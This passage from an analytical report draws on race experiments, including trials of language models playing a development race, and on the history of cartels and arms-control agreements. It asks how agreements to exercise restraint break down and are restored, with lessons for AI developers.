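In *Promises and Lies* and the other studies above, participants had no lasting technological lead to lose. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han included one in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online, matched them in pairs and asked each to play a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. The player also received points for the round:

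| | Opponent plays Safe | Opponent plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, which gives an average length of nine rounds. The player who had moved further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 points each.

Players who chose Unsafe also risked losing everything they had earned in the race, but only if they won or tied. The probability was then the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a 60 percent maximum, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds therefore faced a 30 percent risk. After each round, players saw each other's move, progress, earnings and risk.

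Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and the data did not support them. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both groups. They also expected a player's willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

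The researchers added the 10 percent group later. Its members played Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more than the other two groups in a direct comparison. But the difference was not significant in regressions that accounted for players' backgrounds and earlier moves. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69 percent of the 10 percent group, 23 percent of the 60 percent group and 43 percent of the 90 percent group.

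Players may have responded so little to the risk partly because the prize made a small lead so valuable that avoiding all risk made little sense, whatever the maximum risk. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the opponent always plays Safe. A player who also always plays Safe ties and gets 59 points. Playing Unsafe once wins the whole prize and, even under the 90 percent maximum, creates only a 10 percent risk of losing everything, so the player can expect about 99 points.

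### What players did after a rival's unsafe move

After their registered predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. Such exploratory findings are weaker evidence because researchers who try many comparisons are likely to find some patterns by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players followed their opponents. In one of the fullest regressions, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe (the chance of Unsafe divided by the chance of Safe) were about 1.9 times as high after the opponent had played Unsafe (coefficient 0.64). For a player with a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe, that would mean an increase to about 65 percent.

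That figure applies to someone who had just played Safe and was level in the race. Adding up the regression's coefficients gives the odds for other situations:

| Previous round | Odds of playing Unsafe when level (after mutual Safe play = 1) | Odds multiplied by, for each step behind |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 1.0 | 1.27 |
| Player Safe, opponent Unsafe | 1.9 | 1.04 |
| Player Unsafe, opponent Safe | 0.8 | 0.81 |
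| Both Unsafe | 2.4 | 0.78 |

The last two rows contain the experiment's closest evidence on recovery. A player who had just played Unsafe had odds of 2.4 of doing so again if the opponent had also played Unsafe, but 0.8, about a third as high, if the opponent had played Safe. If the opponent's choice caused this difference, one player could help end a race by stopping first. The regression cannot show that it did, because pairs in which the opponent played Safe may have been more cautious from the start.

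Another analysis of the same data uses the kind of model that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered, which allows some pairs to be more prone to Unsafe play than others. In this model, the coefficient for an opponent's Unsafe move falls to 0.28, meaning that the odds of playing Unsafe are about 1.3 times as high after such a move, and the effect is not quite statistically significant. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs, since two aggressive players can seem to provoke each other when both would have played Unsafe anyway.

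The evidence for an effect of falling behind, which the paper's title refers to, is weaker still. The effect is clearest after both players have played Safe, but even then it is barely statistically significant in one of the two fullest regressions and not significant in the other. The table shows almost no effect when a player has played Safe and the opponent has just played Unsafe, which is where it would matter most for AI companies. After a player's own Unsafe move, falling further behind was associated with less Unsafe play.

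Players who opened with Unsafe also had 1.2 to 1.3 times the odds of choosing it later, though this difference was no longer significant at the usual level in the fullest regression. The first move may simply reflect a player's preference for racing, or it may influence how the pair plays afterward, which would be a form of path dependence. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because players chose their own first moves.

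All these factors explain only a small part of what players did. The experiment also leaves out the shared danger that most models of AI races include. An Unsafe player risked only their own earnings, and a loser could not suffer a setback. So Fernández Domingos and Han could not test whether fear of a shared disaster leads rivals back to restraint.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven AI language models. Copies of each model played each other, producing 60 sequences of moves per model. The researchers compared the first five rounds with those of 340 people from the earlier experiment.

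| Players | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

People's behaviour also varied more than the models'. A program that grouped similar sequences found eleven common patterns, all of which occurred among the human players. Three of these patterns accounted for 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's sequences, and two accounted for all of Claude Opus 5's.

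An AI model can match the human average without playing as people do. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people did next, with 48 percent of the total weight in a statistical model. For GPT-5.4-nano, whose average was closest to the human one, that move carried only 7 percent of the weight. Claude Sonnet 5 responded to its opponent's last move about as strongly as people did, with 51 percent, but played Unsafe less than half as often as they did. Claude Opus 5 responded mostly to the maximum risk, playing Unsafe almost every time when it was low and almost never when it was high.

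The models were also sensitive to instructions. Pham and colleagues told some of them that the company's executive was cautious or liked risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured taste for risk had almost no relation to how they played. A researcher who used language models as substitutes for human players could therefore get nearly any result by choosing the model and the wording.

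The models may not have understood the game well enough for their choices to count as strategy. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent of the time. Stronger models might do better, but the researchers did not test the seven models this way. They describe all their findings as exploratory.

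Pham and colleagues also tested the two GPT models in races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players. Adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so these results don't contradict the mathematical models in which more competitors make restraint harder.

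### Role-playing the race

Role-play exercises gain realism by giving researchers less control over the players, who can negotiate, lie, spy on each other and sign treaties. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The sessions are now a historical record of how people imagined the AI race at that time.

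Most sessions had 8 to 12 participants, divided into teams that played the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies. In each turn, a team chose up to two political actions and divided its research effort among different AI projects. It could keep either decision secret. The goal of the race was radically transformative AI, the game's term for a technology that would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deployed such a system, dice helped decide whether it was safe.

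Only a few sessions produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. In those sessions, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity chose to cheat. Companies also told governments how important safety was while cutting corners on it themselves. In almost all sessions, the facilitator offered teams the option to delay deployment over safety concerns, and no team took it.

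Agreements could also break down without a breach. When an election in the game replaced a Democratic president with a Republican one, the change usually disrupted the other teams' trust and existing agreements. The amount of disruption depended on how participants imagined the new president. A new chief executive at an AI company could have a similar effect.

According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the best outcomes in the game came from recognizing the danger early, building trust over years and agreeing on strict verification. Hasty agreements near the end often led to cheating and then to cyberattacks or military conflict. Part of the benefit of verification was built into the rules, because the facilitator told teams how easy it would be to cheat based on how much effort had gone into verification.

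The end of the game probably encouraged cheating too, since nobody could punish a team for what it did in the final turn. It also left teams no time to renew a broken agreement. Real companies do not know in advance which turn will be the last.

These findings are the recollections of three facilitators who also designed the game and wrote the paper with a colleague. They filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions and don't give counts for most of the patterns they describe. Many participants worked in AI or were training to do so, so their ideas were better informed, but they may also have acted out a story about AI races that they already believed. But in the clearest result, even people who worried about AI risk did not delay deployment once they were playing to win.

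### From players to companies

*Promises and Lies* and Brandts and Cooper's study deal directly with recovery, and Fudenberg and colleagues measured some of it, but the players in these experiments did not compete for a technological lead. The studies framed as AI races include such a lead, but they mostly show how unsafe behaviour starts and spreads. None of these race studies established an agreement, had someone break it, and then tested different ways of restoring it.

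An experiment could combine the two. Pairs of players might agree to develop safely, and the experimenters would then cause a breach, sometimes in the open and sometimes hidden by a false report. They could then compare an apology, a fine and a period in which the offender waits for the other player to catch up. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest related tests of commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns.

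Even a good experiment of this kind would involve small sums. Participants in the Harvard experiment earned an average of $22 for about 90 minutes, and those in the online race got £2 plus a bonus of at most £5 for about 20 minutes. The Harvard participants took an average of 1.3 seconds per decision. A frontier developer's managers may discuss a pause for weeks, with advice from lawyers and safety researchers, and billions of dollars may depend on the result.

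This difference could change behaviour in either direction. Careful discussion might stop a company from retaliating in anger over an accident, but it might also help the company find a breach that rivals cannot detect. Higher stakes make a disaster more frightening, but they also make a lead more valuable and forgiveness riskier than in the Harvard game, where a player who forgave the wrong partner lost a few cents.

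Companies are also groups of people with different interests. A chief executive may be ready to trust a rival again while the board or investors are not, and employees may leave if they think the company has given in. In the laboratory, one person could decide to forgive and act on that decision in the next round.

Experiments are more useful for checking ideas about cooperation than for estimating how long a pause would last. They can show that a proposed reaction isn't automatic. Brandts and Cooper's result counts against the assumption that a larger reward always does more to restart cooperation, and Fernández Domingos and Han's failed prediction counts against the assumption that a higher risk always makes competitors more careful. A plan for AI companies should not depend on reactions that fail to appear in a simple game with published rules, unless there is further evidence for them.

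Laboratory players also get to practise. Each person in the Harvard experiment played about ten games with different partners, yet Fudenberg and colleagues concluded that players had not fully learned how best to respond to one another. Frontier developers face the same few rivals throughout and may have only one chance to rebuild an agreement before the technology changes.

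## How business cartels collapsed and re-formed

A cartel is a group of rival sellers who agree to limit output or keep prices high. Its members are companies with large sums at stake, unlike the players in laboratory experiments. Economists have studied hundreds of cartels from the past two centuries, and many of them broke down and re-formed.

Cartel members face some of the same problems as AI developers that agree to restraint. Each member can gain by cheating, and the others often cannot see its discounts or sales. Even where cartels were legal, members generally could not ask a court to enforce the deal.

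A cartel restricts output to raise its members' profits at the expense of buyers, so a successful one pays its members almost at once. An AI developer that holds back, by contrast, gives up revenue now for a lower risk of disaster later, and it shares that benefit with everyone. Cartel members may therefore be more willing to keep an agreement than AI developers would be. But an illegal cartel must hide its meetings and records, while developers could openly invite inspectors.

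### How long cartels lasted and what ended them

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews research on legal and illegal cartels. Across the large samples, the average duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years. About half of the cartels lasted less than five years, and between 12 and 37 percent, depending on the sample, lasted more than ten. For comparison, about 62 percent of new American firms in a study the review cites closed within five years.

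*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7.

Secret cheating ended fewer cartels than theory would suggest. The 2006 survey includes case studies of 19 industries, covering 50 agreements. New competitors were the main cause of breakdown in just over a third of them, and disputes about terms in about a quarter. Only three ended because of cheating. In larger samples, cheating and disagreement together account for between 24 and 59 percent of breakdowns. Separating the two matters because inspectors can catch cheating but can't settle disputes over who deserves a larger share.

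The vitamin B6 cartel gave up in 1994, after Chinese producers outside it raised their share of the world market from 3 percent in 1991 to 48 percent in 1993. No rule among the cartel's members could have solved this problem. An agreement among the leading AI developers would be vulnerable in the same way to a company that had never joined.

Cheating ended few cartels, partly because members expected retaliation. When war stopped the German members of a bromine cartel from exporting, their American partner Dow Chemical saw that they could no longer punish it and began selling in the regions the agreement had reserved for them.

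Cartels with more members did not clearly collapse sooner, although in most of the mathematical models of AI races, restraint becomes harder as competitors are added. Large cartels usually had a trade association to organize them, which may have offset the difficulty. Growth is a more worrying comparison for AI, because Levenstein and Suslow conclude from the earlier studies that very rapid growth and unexpected changes in demand destabilize cartels by attracting newcomers and making the agreed terms out of date. The 2010 study found no such effect from swings in the wider economy, but those swings were mild compared with the wars and the depression in the older samples.

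Levenstein and Suslow found that a cartel was also more likely to break up if one member's income did not cover its interest payments, while general interest rates made no measurable difference. In repeated-game terms, a firm close to bankruptcy has a low discount factor because it may not survive to benefit from later rounds. An AI company that needs a successful release to raise more money could be in a similar position.

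### Breaking down and starting again

In 13 of the 19 industries in the case studies, firms formed another cartel after an earlier one had ended. The larger samples contain similar sequences, including these:

| Industry | Year each agreement began, and how long it lasted |
|---|---|
| Copper | 1888 (2 years), 1918 (4), 1926 (6), 1935 (4), 1968 (19) |
| Sulphur | 1907 (3), 1922 (10), 1934 (5), 1947 (11) |
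| Steel | 1926 (4), 1930 (6 months), 1931 (2 months), 1933 (6) |
| Tin | 1929 (2), 1931 (3), 1935 (2) |

Steel producers never went more than about two years without an agreement during this period, but copper producers twice went almost three decades without one.

Some firms seem to have learned from failure. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade with little success before they formed a cartel in 1894, which lasted eight years. Their next cartel, formed in 1906, lasted fifty years. A historian of the industry attributes its longer life to better means of control and a stronger trade association. The statistical evidence is weaker. Two studies found that cartels with more experience lasted longer, but the effect was statistically significant in only one.

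Experience does not protect an agreement indefinitely. By one estimate in the 2006 survey, a cartel in its tenth year was 28 to 48 percent more likely to dissolve than one in its fifth, perhaps because outsiders had more time to respond to its high prices. In the newer sample, however, the number of surviving cartels fell most sharply in the first few years.

Counting how often cartels re-formed also requires defining a breakdown. Tension among the makers of organic peroxides rose around 1992, and they later gave the European Commission conflicting accounts of it. Two companies said that one cartel had ended and another had begun, while a third said that the same agreement had continued but worked badly for a while.

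### What durable cartels built

Four-fifths of the 81 convicted cartels exchanged figures on sales, production or prices. Some did this through an outsider. Makers of cartonboard sent regular reports to Fides, a company in Zurich, which returned only the combined totals. In a cartel for insulated pipes, each member's auditors certified its yearly sales. Monitoring was so common that Levenstein and Suslow could not detect any effect on how long cartels survived.

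A third of the cartels had agreed in advance on compensation. In the vitamin A cartel, for example, a producer that had sold well over its quota by the end of the year had to buy vitamins from those that had sold too little. The rule applied whether the producer had cheated or had received more orders than expected, so nobody needed to prove cheating. Such a rule avoids a weakness of contrite tit for tat, which restores cooperation only if both sides agree about who was at fault.

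Cartels with compensation rules were significantly less likely to collapse on their own. Cartels that retaliated against a member, about a fifth of the sample, were significantly more likely to collapse. Nearly all the cartels relied on the threat of retaliation, but carrying it out was often a sign of deeper trouble. When the pipe maker Løgstør refused the terms proposed by the industry leader, ABB, prices in major markets fell by 20 percent. The producers kept meeting, although for a time only in groups of two or three.

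These results do not prove that compensation keeps a cartel together, because firms that trust each other are more likely to accept such a scheme. The study also records whether a cartel ever used compensation, but not when. A cartel that survives for ten years has more time to adopt a scheme than one that fails in its first year, so compensation would look helpful even if it did nothing. The same bias should make retaliation look helpful too, so it is more striking that retaliation looks harmful. However, serious disputes could have caused both the retaliation and the collapse.

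Zhou studied 135 cartels that the European Commission had uncovered since 1980 to test whether cartels last longer when their members both exchange information and make transfers to each other. A simple comparison showed no significant link. After Zhou corrected for differences between the cartels that chose to combine these practices and those that didn't, the results were consistent with the theory that the combination prolongs cooperation. The correction relies on language differences between the firms, so it works only if those differences don't also weaken a cartel in other ways.

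Durable cartels also needed a way to change their rules. American sugar refiners met weekly at the Sugar Institute, where they settled points that the original agreement had left open and closed loopholes as members found them. An accused refiner could try to prove its innocence there. Outside the South, the other refiners ignored or matched violations without abandoning the agreement. In the citric acid cartel of 1991 to 1995, senior executives, nicknamed the masters, set the broad terms, and lower-ranking sherpas handled the monthly figures.

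### The railway cartel of the 1880s

The Joint Executive Committee, formed in 1879, tried to control the price of carrying freight, much of it grain, from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. The member railways agreed on market shares and set their own rates, and the committee's office reported weekly how much they had carried. Ships on the Great Lakes competed with the railways until ice closed the lakes each winter.

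The railways' freight rates collapsed several times, notably in 1881, 1884 and 1885, and then recovered. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether changes in demand and costs alone could explain these movements. He rejected that explanation in favour of one in which the railways switched between cooperation and price war. By his estimates, rates were 66 percent higher and traffic a third lower during cooperation than during price wars, so the railways' combined revenue was about 11 percent higher.

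Shippers learned to expect the railway cartel's breakdowns. Grain brokers stored grain in Chicago until the next price war made transport cheap. These stores made a price war more tempting, since the first railway to cut its rates could win a large backlog of business.

Economists disagree about what caused the price wars. Green and Porter's model treats them as punishments that deter cheating when members cannot tell it from weak demand. In a rival theory, by Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner, a cartel has to lower its price when demand is high because cheating is most profitable then. *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (Ellison, 1994) tested both theories on the railway cartel and found some support for Green and Porter's.

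Later work suggests that surprises damaged the cartel more than changes the railways could foresee. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2009), in *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)*, added grain prices to Porter's analysis and traced the cartel's instability to unexpected shocks in the grain market. Lobato and Walsh (1994), in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, found that unexpected changes in demand and the arrival of new railways led to lower rates. They also found that the committee tended to lower its official rates as the reopening of the lakes approached. These cuts were adjustments to competition from ships, but an outsider looking only at the price might have mistaken them for a breakdown.

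Whether the railway cartel succeeded depends on how one interprets its price wars. If they were planned punishments, a single agreement survived them all. Levenstein and Suslow instead count three separate agreements lasting 1.7 years on average, which makes this the least stable cartel among their case studies. The economist Paul MacAvoy argued in 1965 that the railway cartels failed because they could not prevent cheating.

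Debt may have contributed to the railway cartel's breakdowns. *The JEC Revisited* (2009) compares the railways, which had borrowed heavily, with the express companies that delivered parcels during the same years. All the express companies were creditors, and their cartel had no breakdowns. Comparing two cartels cannot establish the cause, but the result fits the finding that financially weak members make poor partners.

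The railways often resumed cooperating soon after a price war, but the causes of the price wars remained. In 1887 Congress banned agreements to pool railway traffic and created a federal commission to regulate the industry. Some historians see the commission as a way for the railways to get government help with the cooperation they had failed to sustain by themselves.

### The oil price war of March and April 2020

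Both of Levenstein and Suslow's studies leave out cartels run by states, because governments also pursue political influence and economic stability. Governments also have means of enforcement that companies lack. The 2020 break between Saudi Arabia and Russia is still useful, because its main steps were public.

Saudi Arabia leads OPEC, a group of oil-exporting countries. Since 2017 OPEC had coordinated its production with Russia and several other non-members as OPEC+. In early March 2020, as the pandemic reduced demand, OPEC proposed that OPEC+ cut output by a further 1.5 million barrels a day. Russia refused on 6 March, partly because earlier cuts had helped American shale producers gain customers. The meeting ended without renewing the existing limits, which were due to expire at the end of the month. This was a dispute about new terms rather than a broken promise, and disputes of this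 kind ended about a quarter of the agreements in the case studies.

Saudi Arabia responded within two days by cutting its April prices by roughly $6 to $8 a barrel. It then announced that it would supply 12.3 million barrels a day, up from about 9.7 million. Brent crude, the international benchmark, fell 24 percent on 9 March, and over the month it fell from about $50 a barrel to about $23.

By a rough calculation, the extra volume could offset little of the fall in price. At $50, 9.7 million barrels a day are worth $485 million, while 12.3 million barrels at $23 are worth $283 million. Russia had much less spare capacity, and the value of its daily output of about 11.3 million barrels fell from $565 million to $260 million. The price war caused only part of these losses, because the pandemic would have lowered prices anyway.

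The United States brokered the return to cooperation. Low prices threatened its oil producers, and it had influence over Saudi Arabia, which relied on American military support. President Trump spoke to both countries' leaders and announced on 2 April that he expected large cuts. Ten days later, OPEC+ agreed to reduce output by 9.7 million barrels a day in May and June, with smaller cuts to follow until April 2022. Saudi Arabia and Russia accepted the same limit of 8.5 million barrels a day. Mexico held up the deal for several days until the others let it make a smaller cut than planned.

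Russia had turned down a modest production cut in March and accepted a far larger one in April. Losses from the price war had changed what each side could expect from holding out. By then, oil pumped during the price war had filled storage tanks. On 20 April, eight days after the deal, the main American oil price closed below zero, as traders paid others to take oil they had nowhere to store.

Some members, including Iraq and Nigeria, produced more than the renewed agreement allowed in its first months, and the group told them to make up for it with deeper cuts later. In July 2021 the United Arab Emirates blocked an extension because it wanted a higher production limit. The dispute could have started another price war, but after about two weeks the group extended the agreement to the end of 2022 and raised the limits of five members, starting that year. Saudi Arabia and Russia were still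 cooperating when the agreement expired.

### What the returns required

To cooperate again, the railways and the oil exporters needed terms that each preferred to continued fighting, and a way to see soon afterwards whether the others were keeping them. They did not need to rebuild trust first. The railways had weekly traffic reports. OPEC+ could use outside estimates of each country's production, and large oil shipments are hard to hide. An AI developer's training runs are harder to observe than rail traffic or oil production.

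The two cartels handled their original disputes differently. The railways resumed much the same arrangement and soon fought again. The oil exporters returned on new terms, corrected later overproduction and changed their limits when a member objected. Two cases cannot show that the new terms caused the different outcomes, especially since the exporters also had a powerful mediator and faced a collapse in demand that hurt them all. But the contrast fits the wider finding that cartels last longer when they can adjust their rules.

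Restraint is also easier to resume in these industries than in AI. A railway can raise its rates again within days, and an oil exporter can make up for a breach by leaving more oil in the ground the next year. An AI developer would have to give up the lasting lead it had gained from a breach, perhaps by sharing access to its new model.

### The cartels nobody has studied

Researchers mostly know about illegal cartels that were caught and legal cartels that left records, and neither group is a random sample of cartels.

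Cartels that fail within weeks seldom attract investigators, so the averages probably overstate how long a new agreement will last. Illegal cartels that were never discovered are missing too, and some may have lasted decades. Almost 80 percent of the 81 convicted cartels ended when authorities intervened, and nobody knows how long they would otherwise have continued. How researchers handle such interruptions can greatly change the average. In one sample of cartels from between the world wars, the average duration is 8.3 years if all are counted, but 3.7 years if those still running when the Second World War began are left out.

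Cartel members influence which cartels are discovered. After authorities caught the chemical company Rhône-Poulenc fixing the price of vitamins, it confessed to another cartel, in the feed additive methionine. That cartel had become largely ineffective because a large competitor refused to join. Rhône-Poulenc did not disclose a third cartel, in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the entire world market. Because of such confessions, many of the cartels on record were already failing.

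Legal cartels avoided this problem but often had help. The longest average duration in the survey, 10 years, was for Japanese export cartels that their government actively supported. AI developers could not assume such support, and competition law may restrict what they can agree on.

The bias in the historical record mainly makes recovery look more likely than it is. Historians tend to study industries with long or eventful records, and firms that tried to cooperate once and gave up leave little to study. The many recorded recoveries show that rivals can restore an agreement without a court to enforce it, but not how often such attempts succeed.

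Some rivals merged after failing to cooperate, as firms in the Canadian oil industry did when they could not keep a cartel together. Mergers also transformed many American industries in the 25 years after 1890, when the law banned price-fixing but did not yet regulate mergers. A history of cartels records such cases as failures to re-form, even though the firms no longer competed with each other.

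## Arms control agreements and research moratoria after a breach

Arms control agreements and research moratoria are closer to restraint among AI developers than price-fixing is. Governments that limit weapons and scientists who postpone dangerous experiments give something up because they fear what might happen otherwise, whereas cartel members hold back to raise their profits. Most of these agreements also work without a court that could enforce them, and a government that breaks an arms agreement can keep the weapons it has gained.

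### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how public alarm about radioactive fallout pushed the three governments to stop. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year if the other two did the same. All three hurried through some last tests, and the moratorium began in November.

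The three governments made separate but similar promises, and no inspectors checked whether they kept them. That summer, scientists from both sides had concluded in Geneva that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But an underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted any permanent treaty to let inspectors visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the United States was suggesting 20 visits and the Soviet Union three.

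The armed forces on both sides wanted to resume nuclear testing. In early 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff were urging President Kennedy to do so, according to the U.S. State Department's official history, *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was under similar pressure, and on 30 August, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, after three Soviet explosions. A Soviet negotiator later said that the United States had been ahead in weapons and that his country could not let it keep that advantage. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

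After the breach, the United States would no longer accept the old terms. The Harvard Crimson reported in March 1962 that Kennedy considered another uninspected moratorium too dangerous, partly because scientists would not keep preparing tests that might never take place. In his *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963), Kennedy put off some tests while talks continued but said he had "no intention of again accepting an indefinite moratorium". Uninspected promises had been enough to start restraint in 1958 but were not enough to restart it, which is an example of hysteresis.

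A test ban treaty that left out underground tests would not need on-site inspectors, because an atmospheric explosion scatters debris that other countries can detect from outside the tester's territory. The United States proposed such a treaty in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev rejected the idea until late spring 1963, so narrower terms alone were not enough to produce an agreement.

In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Kennedy and Khrushchev both called for new efforts on arms control in the messages that ended the crisis. The Nuclear Museum quotes a later recollection by Glenn Seaborg, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission, that the crisis made Kennedy more devoted to arms control than any other president Seaborg had known.

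Even so, the next round of talks failed. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had offered two to four inspections a year. The negotiator, who had spoken without an interpreter, insisted he had said eight to ten. By July 1963 Khrushchev would not accept any. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the Soviet Union feared inspectors might discover how much it had exaggerated its nuclear strength.

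Once the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests, they reached agreement in ten days. They opened talks in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and on 25 July initialled a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union signed it on 5 August, 23 months after the Soviet Union had resumed testing.

The missile crisis probably made both leaders want an agreement, and leaving out underground tests removed the question they could not settle. Both countries had also just finished large series of tests, so they may have had less to lose by stopping. The leaders also wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Kennedy was most worried about China, and Khrushchev about West Germany.

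Burr and Montford call the narrower treaty a success for public health, but add that it made underground testing routine and so helped both countries keep developing weapons. France and China did not sign and went on testing in the atmosphere for years. If an agreement among AI developers covered only what rivals can observe, developers might likewise move risky work out of sight.

### The naval treaties of 1922, 1930 and 1936

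The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington in 1922 to limit their largest warships. They set the ratio of American, British and Japanese battleship tonnage at 5:5:3. A treaty signed in London in 1930 added limits on smaller warships and put off the building of new battleships until 1937. Both agreements were due to run until the end of 1936.

The governments exchanged figures on new ships, and their naval attachés and intelligence services looked for discrepancies, but no inspectors visited the shipyards. Some Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit, but this cheating did not end the treaties.

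The Washington and London naval treaties ended because Japan wanted a fleet as large as those of the United States and Britain. In 1934 it announced that it would not extend the treaties and began planning the giant Yamato-class battleships, according to *London Naval Treaties*. When the powers met again in London in December 1935, the United States and Britain rejected Japan's demand, and the Japanese delegates walked out on 15 January 1936. Japan's departure was not a breach, because it had given the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required.

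The United States, Britain and France signed a third treaty in March 1936. It limited the size of individual ships and their guns but no longer the total tonnage of each fleet. It also let members exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty did so. Japan would not promise to respect the limits, and within about two years the members had raised them for the size of both guns and battleships. By the end of 1941 Japan was at war with the United States and Britain, and nobody ever restored the treaties.

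According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Western powers took Japan's walkout calmly. Their leaders were sure they would win an arms race, and the *Washington Post* saw "no cause for excitement". Better inspection would not have kept Japan in the treaties, because Japan objected to their terms and did not accuse the other parties of breaking them. The disagreement resembled the disputes over market shares that ended many cartels.

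### American and Russian nuclear forces since 2019

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each country inspected the other's sites until 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. Without inspections, neither government could convince the other, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. Russia then said it would not be the first to deploy such missiles, but dropped that promise in August 2025.

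That left New START, signed in 2010, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year and received regular data on the other's forces. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to resume them. In February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but said it would respect the limits. The United States stopped sharing data in response.

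The treaty allowed only one extension, of five years, which the two governments had used in 2021. Both therefore knew that the limits would end in February 2026 unless they negotiated a new agreement. In the theory of repeated games, a known final round undermines cooperation in the rounds before it. But governments can agree to start a new game by replacing an expiring treaty, as earlier governments had done.

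This time they did not. Russia offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, and says it got no answer, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. The Polish defence site Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START* reports that President Trump turned the offer down. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*, published that October, says the two countries had no arms control treaties, tacit understandings or negotiations for the first time since the 1970s.

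The American government wants any new limits to include China. Portal Obronny cites estimates of about 600 Chinese warheads, against 3,700 in the American stockpile and 4,400 in the Russian one. A freeze would therefore keep China's arsenal smaller than the other two, much as the naval treaties had kept Japan's fleet smaller than its rivals'. China also relies on secrecy to protect its smaller force from a first strike, so inspections that would reassure the United States and Russia could make China feel less safe.

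On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, limits or means of verification. The next day, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026), Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to say that formal talks would begin, either with the United States alone or with China as well.

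The leaders also repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that nobody can win a nuclear war. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the original with helping to prepare the INF Treaty two years later. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which include the United States, China and Russia, used the same words in January 2022, but Portal Obronny notes that their dialogue has produced no measurable arms control since it began in 2010.

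Some cooperation has survived. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* points out that the United States and Russia still use Cold War arrangements for reducing nuclear risk, such as notifying each other before certain missile launches. Each also runs a communications centre around the clock. Like the exchange of jailbreaks among AI developers, these measures give away little and help both sides avoid a mistake.

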